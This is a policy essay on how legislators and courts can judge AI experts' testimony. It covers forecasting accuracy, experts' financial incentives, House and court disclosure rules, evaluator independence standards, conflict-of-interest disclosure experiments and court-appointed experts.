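In Morris's model, reputation also gives biased advisers a reason to moderate their advice and helps listeners work out who is biased. Either benefit can outweigh the loss, so Morris does not conclude that listeners should ignore reputation. His model leaves out evidence, since the adviser can only announce a conclusion. A researcher who can show the senators her test results, and let someone else repeat the tests, depends much less on her reputation.

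### Tetlock on fame and accuracy

Tetlock began asking experts for predictions in the 1980s and scored them for about 20 years. According to Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't*, the 284 participants included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and they answered anonymously. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or growing stronger, and that the expert divided ten points among them. Gardner and Tetlock put the total at about 28,000 predictions, while the Journal of Accountancy gives 82,361. Both totals probably cover the same answers, since each question called for three probabilities.

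The average expert did barely better than someone who gave every outcome an equal chance, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Tetlock reports that optimists gave a 65 per cent chance to rosy ten-year scenarios that came true 15 per cent of the time, and that pessimists gave a 70 per cent chance to bleak ones that came true 12 per cent of the time.

Tetlock found that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than colleagues who worked far from the limelight, as quoted by the critic Louis Menand in *Everybody's an Expert*. But the main difference he found between good and bad forecasters was their style of thinking. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas and are readier to say "however", were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big idea. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) therefore overstates the role of fame when it calls it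 the one consistent difference between good and bad forecasters. Fame is only loosely associated with the hedgehog style. A passage from Tetlock's book, reproduced in Stafforini's *quotes balance foxes and hedgehogs*, gives a correlation of 0.28 between balanced thinking and staying out of the limelight, which means that one accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the other.

Tetlock tested whether attention goes to accurate experts and found that it tends not to. His study does not show that appearing in public makes people careless. The experts answered anonymously, so he did not test whether they would have been more careful with their reputations at stake. He also thinks cause and effect run both ways, since overconfident experts are more quotable and may also seek more attention.

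Hedgehogs were slow to learn from their mistakes. Collins reports that when events surprised them, they changed their minds by only 19 per cent of the amount required by probability theory, compared with 59 per cent for foxes. Some said they had made "the right mistake" because it is better to be safe than sorry, a defence that anyone who warns about AI might also use. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for this defence, and the hedgehogs still scored worse than the foxes. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he said that hedgehogs usually belong to a political or theoretical movement. Fellow members have good reason to forgive a bad forecast that supported the cause.

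The economist Bryan Caplan greatly admired the study but argued in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005) that it was too hard on experts. He said the study asked difficult questions and offered only plausible answers, so experts had little chance to show what they knew that other people didn't. *The trouble with experts* puts more of the blame on politicians, who seize on experts' most extreme views and overlook what most experts agree on. A committee chair who chooses the witnesses is well placed to do this.

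Later research also suggests that overconfidence can be partly corrected. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that the confidence of thousands of volunteers roughly matched their accuracy, and that training reduced the overconfidence that remained. The volunteers knew that someone would score their forecasts, and the answers usually arrived within months, so their situation was closer to a weather forecaster's than to a television pundit's.

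### What audiences reward

Even when predictions are checked quickly and with certainty, reputation may not keep experts accurate if their audience doesn't mind errors. For *Pundits*, Smith and Wooten (2013) collected 1.6 million sports predictions from Twitter, starting just before the 2012 baseball playoffs. They rated the confidence of each prediction (whether a team would "destroy" another or merely "beat" it) and compared confidence and accuracy with the account's number of followers. For professional pundits, predicting every playoff game correctly was associated with a rise in popularity of about 3.5 per cent, while consistent confidence was associated with a rise of almost 17 per cent. For amateurs, the figures were 7 and almost 20 per cent. Since no editor had chosen the amateurs, the preference for confidence seems to come from the public as well as the media.

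Committee members often first meet an expert because the public already knows her name, although they have more reason to be demanding than baseball fans do. Fans lose very little by following a bad forecaster, but a legislator who relies on a bad expert may lose a lot.

One successful prediction is poor evidence of skill. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang showed in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that someone who correctly predicts an extreme event may be a worse forecaster than average, because people who often make extreme predictions will sometimes get one right. They tested this on interest-rate and inflation forecasts from the Wall Street Journal. The analyst with the most correct unusual forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5 per cent on average, compared with 17.4 per cent for the others, according to Harvard Business Review's *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*.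 An expert famous for predicting one AI breakthrough may likewise have made many similar predictions that were wrong.

Rivalry encourages extreme predictions. Steve LeCompte, who reviews investment research, summarises a 2007 model by Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler in which forecasters gain by outdoing each other and so state more extreme probabilities than they believe. If nine experts give a major AI-assisted cyberattack next year a 20 per cent chance, a tenth who says 25 per cent will attract little notice even if the attack happens, whereas one who says 90 per cent will get credit for predicting it.

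### How AI experts have scored

Nobody seems to have compared how often the media quote particular AI experts with how accurate those experts have been. There is also little research on whom journalists quote about AI. In 2018, before ChatGPT made AI a constant subject of news, the Reuters Institute at Oxford University examined British coverage of AI and found that about a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

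The best data on forecasters' accuracy come from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known answers. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. On average, specialists had given the progress AI made on four tests of ability a 25 per cent chance, and superforecasters had given it 10 per cent. Superforecasters also gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

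So far, such scores don't help a legislator decide whom to believe about extinction. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these short-term questions and how dangerous they thought AI or other threats would be by 2100.

The same institute runs LEAP, whose experts have generally expected slower progress than the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2027. Many who gave low figures noted that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after a solution is published.

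The panel has since moved slightly towards the companies' view. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts who answered both surveys raised their average rating of AI's importance by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, on a scale where electricity rates 8.

Two of the field's most famous scientists have made well-known mistakes in opposite directions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ many radiologists, and Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a system trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots soon answered questions like this correctly, though LeCun's defenders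 reply that a right answer does not prove understanding.

Critics still quote both remarks. Yet Hinton, who now warns that AI could wipe out humanity, and LeCun, who dismisses that fear, remain two of the most sought-after experts on the subject. Both became famous for inventing methods that modern AI uses, and a bad forecast doesn't undo that work. An expert whose reputation is that secure has little reason to be careful about predictions.

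### What visibility pays

An expert who has no client can still gain a great deal from being well known. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares sell *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and their research institute raises money from people who share their fears. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna sell *The AI Con* (2025), which argues that companies exaggerate what AI can do, and Hanna's research institute depends on grants. Prominent people on either side can charge for speeches, and committees are more likely to have heard of them. Stuart Russell's fame probably helps explain why Musk's side paid him several times the usual rate for an expert witness.

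Investors pay experts far more. Ilya Sutskever, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, left to found Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion in 2024, within months of its launch and without a product. LeCun left Meta to start his own company, and in December 2025 the Financial Times reported that he was seeking about €500 million for it. Their scientific records no doubt mattered most to investors, but each man's public position on where AI is heading was also part of what he offered them.

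The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk that Hendrycks organised. Critics say such warnings promote the companies' products by implying that the software is powerful enough to end the world. Leach quotes the linguist Bender making a broader charge, that "AI" is itself a marketing term that makes automation sound "sophisticated, powerful, or magical" and helps companies avoid accountability.

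An early example was GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company held back the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, and the decision brought the model enormous publicity. OpenAI released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics took this as proof of a stunt, but it is also consistent with a sincere precaution that turned out to be unnecessary.

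Some warnings work as sales pitches. When Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years, workers would have heard a threat, but investors could have inferred that Anthropic's product might replace a large share of the world's paid labour. That does not make the forecast insincere or false. Independent forecasters with nothing to sell underestimated progress in the tournament, which is evidence against the idea that talk of rapid progress was mostly hype. The tournament results don't show that the warnings of catastrophe are right.

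A better test is whether speakers support measures that would restrict them. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Senate that the government should license the most capable models. Yet the next year OpenAI opposed the much lighter duties in California's SB 1047, arguing that such rules should be federal. Anthropic cautiously supported them. Officials would be justified in giving more weight to a company's warning when the company also backs a specific rule that would bind it.

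The charge that warnings about AI are advertising fits independent scientists poorly. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Yoshua Bengio had no chatbot to promote when he called for a pause. They may enjoy the attention or want to stay consistent with their past statements, but those motives apply equally to scientists who say there is nothing to fear.

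### What warning costs

Some people have lost or risked a great deal by speaking out. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell lost their jobs at Google after the dispute over their paper on language models, and Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth. Gebru and Mitchell were warning about bias and energy use, and Kokotajlo about catastrophe, so the risk isn't limited to people with one kind of concern. People who accept such losses are probably sincere, but they can still be wrong, and someone who has given up a career for a belief may find it especially hard to abandon.

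An expert who loses a job after raising concerns can also end up better off. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young researcher, in April 2024. He said that a major reason was a memo he had sent to board members about the company's weak security. OpenAI accused him of leaking information and denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AI as capable as a human expert could plausibly arrive by 2027. The essays made him famous, and by 2025 he was running an investment fund of more than $1.5 billion that bet on the growth of AI. Few people who lose a job for raising concerns gain an audience like his. Committees are much less likely to invite the rest, so officials have little chance to learn what they would have said.

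## Does disclosure let listeners correct for an interest?

When officials can't rely on reputation to keep experts accurate, they can still ask who pays the experts and adjust for the answer. Disclosure takes little effort and excludes no one from testifying, so it is often the first remedy people propose. It works only if the rules cover the interests that matter, experts report them, and listeners know how far to adjust.

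### What experts have to reveal

| Setting | What an outside expert must disclose | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| US federal civil courts | Pay for the case, and expert testimony in the past four years | Shares, grants and other work for the same side, unless a lawyer asks |
| US House | Federal and foreign government money related to the hearing, and whether she holds a position of trust in an interested organisation | Most private money |
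| US Senate | Nothing about funding under the chamber's general rules | Any funding the committee does not ask about |
| UK Parliament | No standard funding form, though a committee can ask about interests | Any interest the committee does not ask about |
| Public comments to US agencies | Generally nothing | All funding, and often the commenter's name |

Courts require the most disclosure. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an expert hired for a lawsuit must sign a report that lists her opinions, her reasons, the facts she considered, her publications from the past ten years, her pay and her recent cases. She does not have to volunteer that she owns shares in the defendant's main rival, or that a foundation with a view on the case funds her laboratory. But the opposing lawyer can question her under oath about both, using the report as a starting point.

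Rule 26 requires less disclosure for a developer's own staff. If an engineer's job does not regularly involve expert testimony, the developer can usually call her as an expert after filing only a summary of her opinions and the main facts behind them. The summary need not mention her salary or shares. Jurors will know that she works for the developer, but they may not realise that her shares are worth, say, ten times her salary.

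The Senate's standing rules require witnesses to file a written statement before a hearing, but not to list their funders. None of the 21 witnesses at the AI hearings that Leach studied had to file a funding form under those rules, whether they came from OpenAI, a university or a group supported by Open Philanthropy. In the UK, MPs who sit on a committee must declare their relevant interests, as must the specialist advisers whom committees appoint, but witnesses have no equivalent form to complete.

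Anyone can comment on a proposed US regulation, and many agencies accept anonymous comments. In 2013, however, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration invited people commenting on its proposed limits for silica dust to say who had funded the research they submitted and whether the funder could review it before publication. Answering was voluntary, but a group of senators objected that the request could discourage people from commenting.

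### The House form, question by question

The House has the most detailed disclosure rule for legislative witnesses, and its committees turn that rule into a Truth in Testimony form. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Witness Disclosure Requirement* (2025) has seven questions. Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at a Vanderbilt University policy centre, signed a copy on 2 June 2025.

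The first three questions ask for the witness's name, title and the organisations he represents. Ramzanali wrote "self" for the organisations. Question 4 asks whether he is testifying for a government body, because government witnesses can skip the next two questions.

Question 5 requires the witness to list federal grants and contracts, and contracts or payments from foreign governments, but only if they relate to the subject of the hearing. It covers money that went to the witness or to an organisation he represents. Ramzanali answered "N/A". He was representing only himself, so he did not have to list grants to his university. His answer was proper under the rule, and nothing suggests that he was hiding anything.

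The House rule requires these disclosures for the past 36 months. The Energy and Commerce form goes back to the start of 2020, while a House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology form from the same month covers only 36 months. A researcher who received a federal grant in 2021 could therefore have had to report it to Energy and Commerce but not to the Science Committee.

In Question 6, witnesses state whether they are a fiduciary of any organisation with an interest in the subject. A fiduciary is someone with a duty to act in an organisation's interests, and the rule's examples include directors, officers and advisers. The form has only "yes" and "no" boxes, with no space to name the organisation. The chief executive of an AI company and an unpaid board member of a civil liberties charity would both tick "yes". Witnesses are also asked for a CV in Question 7, which may show the connection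 if they chose to list it.

The form misses many of the interests that come up most often in AI policy:

| Interest related to the hearing | Does the form reveal it? |
|---|---|
| A grant from the US National Science Foundation | Yes, with the amount |
| Payment from a foreign government's AI institute | Yes, with the amount and country |
| A research grant from an AI company | No |
| A salary funded by a foundation worried about AI risk | No |
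| Consulting fees from a developer, or from lawyers suing one | No, though someone who counts as an adviser must answer "yes" to Question 6 |
| Shares in an AI company | No, unless the witness is also a director, officer or other fiduciary |

A professor testifying to the House would have to report a $50,000 federal grant for AI research. The House form would not have required Ifeoma Ajunwa to report her programme's much larger gift from Microsoft, Dan Hendrycks to report his organisation's grants from Open Philanthropy, or Stuart Russell to report his fees from Musk's side. At the May 2025 hearing on state AI laws, the R Street Institute and the AI Now Institute sent witnesses with opposing views, and the form did not require either institute to name its private donors.

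These gaps partly reflect the rule's history. The rule originally covered money from the US government. The House added foreign government money in 2015, after a New York Times investigation found that foreign governments had given heavily to Washington think tanks. Neither version was designed for a field whose main funders are companies and wealthy individuals.

### How well witnesses complied

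The best evidence on compliance comes from *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). POGO examined the forms that non-governmental witnesses filed with three House committees from 2016 to 2018. About 10 per cent of witnesses at Foreign Affairs and about 26 per cent at Appropriations had not filed a form. Only seven Appropriations witnesses reported relevant foreign funding, and just three of those gave the details the rule required.

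POGO could find no public form for about 77 per cent of witnesses at Armed Services. The share who failed to file may be lower, because the committee said it had not posted every form it received, and it put at least three online after POGO asked. Until a form was posted, though, people outside the committee could not use it.

Witnesses who did file could interpret the questions narrowly. The United Arab Emirates gave at least $1 million to the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, in 2017, but none of the forms POGO reviewed from the Council's experts reported foreign money related to the hearing. The experts may have been following the rule, since a donor can care about a subject without having paid for work on it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, reported relevant funding on six of the 20 forms POGO found from its experts, but combined the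 amounts instead of listing them by country.

The rule also exempted an organisation's funding from disclosure if the committee had invited its expert in a personal capacity. A House Rules Committee spokesman told POGO that whether an invitation was personal depended on its wording. Witnesses from the Brookings Institution used their Brookings titles and sometimes cited Brookings research, but stated on their forms that they were speaking only for themselves. Most still answered "yes" to the funding questions as a precaution and linked to a list of donors.

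Some witnesses wanted to disclose more and could not. After testifying about Turkey, Naz Durakoglu of the Atlantic Council tried to amend her disclosure form to include Turkish money the Council had received for a conference. Subcommittee staff told her that the change was unnecessary and that the form could not be amended because it was already in the record.

POGO was campaigning for stricter rules, and one of its directors had worked on the 2015 change for the congresswoman who proposed it. POGO disclosed this at the end of its report. Its filing counts come from public records, so others can check them.

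In January 2021 the House tightened the rule by adding the question about fiduciary roles and explicitly including foreign grants. It also set the reporting period at 36 months, whereas the old rule covered the current calendar year and the previous two. Committees must now post forms 24 hours before the witness appears if practicable, and no later than a day afterwards.

The House did not adopt POGO's most important proposals. Witnesses still decide which money is related to the hearing, and the rule still covers an organisation's funding only if the witness represents that organisation. The rule also sets no penalty for leaving something out. POGO had suggested barring offenders from testifying again, which might deter a think tank that testifies every month but would do little to deter an AI executive who would rather not testify.

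### AEF-1 and the testers

Officials also rely on testers who may never appear before them, and no House form covers test reports. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, has written a voluntary standard for such reports, called AEF-1. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, AEF-1 is a standard and checklist dated 4 December 2025, and Transluce founded and chairs the forum.

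AEF-1 is mostly about the conditions in which evaluators work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as requiring enough access to the model, computing power and time, as well as control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. At a minimum, evaluators should be able to put open-ended queries to the model. An official reading a report that followed the standard would therefore learn whether the testers had three days or three months, and whether the developer had chosen the questions. These conditions can matter more than the fee, because an unpaid tester with only three days may have missed the problem.

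The standard also covers conflicts of interest, but its critics find that part weak. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that its check on employment overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and open job offers. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) reads the standard as requiring an evaluator to disclose if a competitor of the tested company owns part of the evaluator, but not expressly barring a competitor from controlling it. He also objects that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

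To show how these gaps could combine, he invents an evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, then tests that company with money from their father's charity. The company is also courting the father as an investor, and during the test the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. The example is exaggerated, but people in this field do move between developers, evaluators and funders. The pending job offer is the most serious gap because it gives an evaluator a direct reason to please the company, and a reader could not discover it from public records.

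An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traced ties among the forum's twelve member organisations. For example, one METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman has his own position to defend, since he calls the idea that AI is about to destroy humanity a "crank" claim. His list of job histories is still useful to readers who disagree with him about that.

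The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, asks for stricter terms where evaluators work inside companies. It says that evaluators should disclose and mitigate potential conflicts, that leading AI companies should not own or govern evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no reward should depend on their findings. These terms prohibit some of the ties that AEF-1, on Bak-Coleman's reading, only requires evaluators to disclose.

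The organisations that helped write AEF-1 are easier to identify than those that follow it. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that its staff contributed to the standard, but that is not a promise to apply it. Transluce has made a firmer commitment by agreeing to set out its working conditions at OpenAI under AEF-1. Forum membership does not show that an organisation uses the standard in every report.

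METR's policy is to mitigate conflicts of interest where it can and disclose any that remain in its reports on companies. This keeps trivial ties out of the reports, but it also lets METR decide which conflicts it has dealt with. A reader might want to know that an evaluator's spouse works for the company even if METR has kept that evaluator away from the final decision. Charnock and colleagues suggest that agreements with developers could require evaluators to disclose personal and professional conflicts as well as financial ones. Brundage and colleagues would make disclosure of auditors' financial relationships mandatory.

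Naming the funder may not show readers how much power the funder has. In a study of twelve African evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues treated a philanthropic grant as giving evaluators control of their resources for as long as it lasted, but free computing credit from a company as giving only partial control, because the company could withdraw it. Bak-Coleman is more worried about the philanthropic money. Both concerns are reasonable, since a foundation that can't take back this year's grant can still refuse next year's. A useful disclosure would therefore state where the money came from, when it runs out, and who can stop it early.

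### The coin-jar experiment

Even a complete disclosure helps only if the listener uses it well. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this by having students estimate the value of coins in a jar. According to *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, the experiment used 146 students and six jars, each holding between $10.01 and $27.06. Estimators had good reason to want advice, because they saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, while advisers could handle it and study it for as long as they liked.

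The researchers paid the estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers for the estimator's accuracy and others for getting the estimator to guess high. In some pairs with a conflict of interest, the estimator learned how the adviser was paid.

| How the adviser was paid | Average advice | Average guess by the estimator |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | About $16.50 | About $14 |
| For high guesses, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
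| For high guesses, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosing the conflict made the estimators discount the advice by about $6, compared with a little over $3 when they didn't know about it. But the advisers had raised their advice by $4, which was more than the extra discount, so the estimators' guesses ended up higher than if they hadn't been told about the conflict.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. One is moral licensing, in which an adviser who has warned her listener feels freer to mislead him. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser overstates her view to offset the discount she expects him to apply. Suppose a researcher thinks a model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, and expects senators to halve her estimate because a safety foundation pays her. She might say 20 per cent so that they end up at 10.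 If they don't halve it, she has misled them. If the next witness honestly says 10 per cent, they may halve that to 5.

In Stephen Morris's model of reputation, by contrast, an adviser shades her advice away from the suspected bias. Whether this incentive outweighs the incentive to exaggerate probably depends on whether she expects to advise the same people again. A witness in a single lawsuit has more reason to exaggerate than one who hopes to advise the same committee for years.

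### What later studies found

The effect on advisers has held up better than the effect on listeners. In further experiments, including one with house prices, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*) found that advisers again inflated their recommendations more when listeners knew about the conflict. Sunita Sah successfully repeated the research in 2019. Like the original team, she found little or no evidence that disclosure made listeners' estimates higher or less accurate. She also found little sign that it made listeners discount the advice more, which disclosure is meant to help them do.

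Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. In *The burden of disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found across six experiments that disclosure made people trust conflicted advice less but could make them feel more obliged to follow it, because rejecting it would deny the adviser her reward or look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone else made the disclosure, when people could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later. This problem should be smaller for jurors and legislators than for a patient facing her surgeon, because jurors deliberate without the expert in the room and legislators usually vote weeks after a hearing. The pressure is also a reason to circulate a disclosure form before a hearing instead of having the witness disclose the interest in person.

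In *Biased Advice* (2010), the legal scholar Christopher Robertson repeated and extended the coin-jar research. He concluded that disclosure can help when the adviser knows only a little more than the listener, but can do harm when the gap in expertise is large. That is discouraging for AI, where the gap is often enormous. A senator who distrusts an expert's interpretation of a model's hidden reasoning has no independent estimate to use instead.

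Robertson also found that disclosing a conflict may hurt listeners when the advice is not in fact biased, which is the majority of situations. Suppose two paid consultants each tell a committee that a developer's model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious accident. One believes it, while the other privately thinks the chance is 20 per cent. Both disclose the same fee. A senator who ignores the fees will match the first consultant's real opinion and be 10 points out on the second's. If she raises both estimates to 15 per cent, she will cut her error on the second to 5 points but will now also be 5 points out on the first, who told her the truth.

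Disclosure worked better in Robertson's experiments when listeners could also consult an unbiased adviser. Having one was the strongest influence on how well listeners did, but they were poor judges of when they needed one.

All of these experiments leave out protections that exist in some real settings. A student who exaggerates the value of a coin jar faces no oath, cross-examination or professional embarrassment. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), Cary Deck and Dustin Tracy used coin jars again but gave advisers reputations to protect. They still concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and added that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Competition is weaker in a committee hearing, because the chair can invite witnesses who all share an interest.

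Disclosure can also change which conflicts people accept. In most of the experiments, advisers could not choose how the researchers paid them. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers avoid the conflict, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it. A professor might turn down a $5,000 consulting job if she knew that every committee would hear about it.

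Evidence from medicine suggests that disclosure deters small payments more than large ones. Several American laws have required drug companies to disclose their payments to doctors, and *Keeping a Clean Reputation* summarises the research on them. Where states published the payments, doctors who had accepted less than $100 received less afterwards, but those who had accepted more than $100 received more. The federal law had little effect on the average payment and led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors. If AI experts reacted similarly, disclosure would discourage occasional speaking fees but leave large consulting contracts in place.

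A disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug. But it reduced them for cheap generics as well as branded drugs, so it is not clear that doctors were merely correcting a bias towards the companies that paid them.

### Jurors and experts' fees

Jurors react to what an expert earns. Joel Cooper and Isaac Neuhaus (2000), in *The "Hired Gun" Effect*, gave mock jurors a civil case and varied the expert's pay, credentials and history of testifying. Jurors disliked and disbelieved experts who were highly paid and testified often, especially when the testimony was complex. The reason may be that people judge the witness when they can't follow the argument. This suggests that the fee will matter most in complex cases, such as those about AI.

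Real jurors may be more careful. Sanja Kutnjak Ivković and Valerie Hans (2003) interviewed 55 jurors from seven civil trials and found that they weighed both the content of expert testimony and the expert's background and motives.

Neither study shows that jurors discount testimony by the right amount, and an expert's hourly rate is a poor guide to how much they should. In Murrie's experiment, the prosecution and defence experts earned the same fee, yet their scores differed. A juror would have learned far more from knowing which side hired them than from knowing the fee. Russell's fee was several times the usual rate, but he had been giving the same warnings for years. If an expert charging $400 an hour formed her opinion after the lawyers called, there would be more reason to suspect that being hired influenced it, but jurors might discount her testimony less because her fee was lower.

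Disclosing fees may also be less useful when both experts are paid similar amounts. If the plaintiff's expert earns $900 an hour and the developer's earns $1,000, a juror may distrust both equally and be no closer to knowing which is right. The past cases and the reasons for the opinion are probably more useful parts of a Rule 26 report, because a lawyer can use them to show that an expert applied a different standard to a similar product the year before.

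### Disclosure for people outside the room

Supporters of disclosure can reasonably reply that even if listeners correct badly on the spot, the information is still valuable to journalists, rival experts and opposing lawyers, who have more time and a stronger motive to investigate.

In POGO's review, for example, staff compared the Atlantic Council's forms with the Council's own list of donors, which they could not have done if the forms had been secret. A form also puts the witness's answer on record, so others can check it later. Over time, public records of funding would let researchers study whether experts with a particular kind of funder reach different conclusions, as researchers have done with credit ratings and drug payments.

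The evidence from the AI cases is more mixed. Publicity led Hendrycks to give up his stake in Gray Swan and led Epoch to explain OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, which supports the argument for openness. But journalists had to work out Hendrycks's conflict themselves, and Casper and colleagues had to work out the company roles missing from an AI policy article. The FrontierMath disclosure came too late for the mathematicians who had already written problems.

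Relying on investigators to find witnesses' ties also produces uneven scrutiny, because they tend to look at famous people and their own opponents. The Tech Transparency Project and Pirate Wires both found real ties, but they might never have looked into a little-known witness who agreed with them. With a standard form, every witness answers the same questions.

Some experts reasonably worry that opponents will use any disclosure to smear them. The Tech Transparency Project's list of academics, for example, counted remote ties alongside substantial ones. A longer disclosure form could make the problem worse if it asked for every remote connection. A fairer and more informative form would ask for the size, date and purpose of each payment, and whether the funder saw the testimony in advance.

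The House could do this by also asking witnesses to list any private funding over, say, $10,000 from the past 36 months that relates to the hearing, any shares in affected companies, any paid work on related lawsuits, and their employer's largest funders. The same questions would cover a developer's consultant, a plaintiff's expert and a researcher on a foundation grant, and they should apply however the committee words its invitation. Small organisations would need some time to collect the answers, and a few donors who value their anonymity might object, but these drawbacks are minor given that witnesses can influence a national law.

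The timing of a disclosure matters as much as its content. A form published the day after a hearing may help a journalist, but it's too late to help a senator decide what to ask. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer in test reports, partly so that readers can judge whether they need further independent testing. Committee staff could make a similar judgement about testimony if they had the form a week before the hearing. If it showed that a witness had a consulting contract, they could look for a second expert without one. Robertson's results suggest that this would help committee members more than telling them to be sceptical of the first.

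## Can the choice and pay of experts be taken out of interested hands?

The listeners in Robertson's experiments did best when they could consult an adviser with no stake in their answer, but someone has to choose and pay that adviser. A party that chooses its own expert can search until it finds a favourable one, and can reward favourable answers if it controls the expert's future work. Courts have long tried to take one or both of these powers from the parties, and legislators are now considering similar schemes for AI testing.

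### Experts chosen by a court

Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a US federal judge can appoint an expert even if neither side asks for one. The judge may invite both sides to suggest names, but can choose anyone willing to serve. The expert gives her findings to both sides, and either side can question her before the trial, call her as a witness and cross-examine her. Both sides can still hire their own experts. In most civil cases the parties pay the appointed expert in shares the judge sets, so neither can use the fee to reward a helpful answer.

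Judges rarely use this power. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed trial judges for a study published in 1993. Only about a fifth had ever appointed an expert, and most of those had done so just once, although a large majority thought appointed experts could be helpful. Many judges said that few of their cases needed one, or that they didn't want to interfere with each side's right to present its own case. A judge may also not realise until shortly before the trial that the two sides' experts have irreconcilable opinions, and may not know whom to ask. A poor party may be unable to pay its share.

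*Oracle v. Google* shows how a court's appointment of an expert can work when the parties can easily afford it. Oracle sued in 2010 over Google's use of Java, a programming language and platform, in its Android phone software. Oracle's expert put the damages as high as $6.1 billion. The judge, William Alsup, rejected that estimate and appointed James Kearl, an economist at Brigham Young University, to make a separate one. Google later put its half of Kearl's fees at almost $1 million.

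The case lasted so long that Kearl developed a possible conflict of interest. In 2014 he testified for Samsung, which makes Android phones, in a patent trial against Apple. Oracle asked Alsup to remove him, and Alsup refused. No jury had to decide the damages, because Google won the 2016 trial and, after further appeals, the Supreme Court ruled for it in 2021. Kearl's appointment gave the court an estimate from someone neither company had picked, but few people suing an AI company could afford half of such a bill. A judge who appoints a neutral expert may also have to check for new ties throughout the case, as Oracle's objection shows.

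A court-appointed expert could be particularly useful when hired experts leave material unexamined. In *Musk v. OpenAI*, nobody asked Stuart Russell to review OpenAI's internal safety files. A judge who thought the files mattered could have appointed an expert to read them, with instructions that neither side had written.

An English judge can order the two sides to share one expert, called a single joint expert. If they can't agree on whom to appoint, the court can choose from a list they prepare or set another method of selection. Each side can send the expert instructions, with a copy to the other side, and both are normally liable for the fee. After reading the report, each side can put written questions to the expert.

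Under the Civil Procedure Rules, the court will normally allow only one expert on each issue in claims worth up to £25,000, so parties in smaller cases commonly share an expert. In large commercial disputes, each side usually still has its own expert. A party that can afford it may also hire a private adviser to look for faults in the joint expert's report. This uses up some of the savings from sharing and again gives the richer side an advantage.

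**Concurrent evidence.** Australian courts often question opposing experts together, a practice known as concurrent evidence or "hot-tubbing". The experts first meet without the lawyers and list where they agree and disagree. At the trial they sit side by side while the judge takes them through each disagreement. They explain their reasons, question each other and then answer the lawyers' questions. This is the usual method in New South Wales's Land and Environment Court and a well-established option in Australia's Federal Court. English courts have had formal rules for it since 2013.

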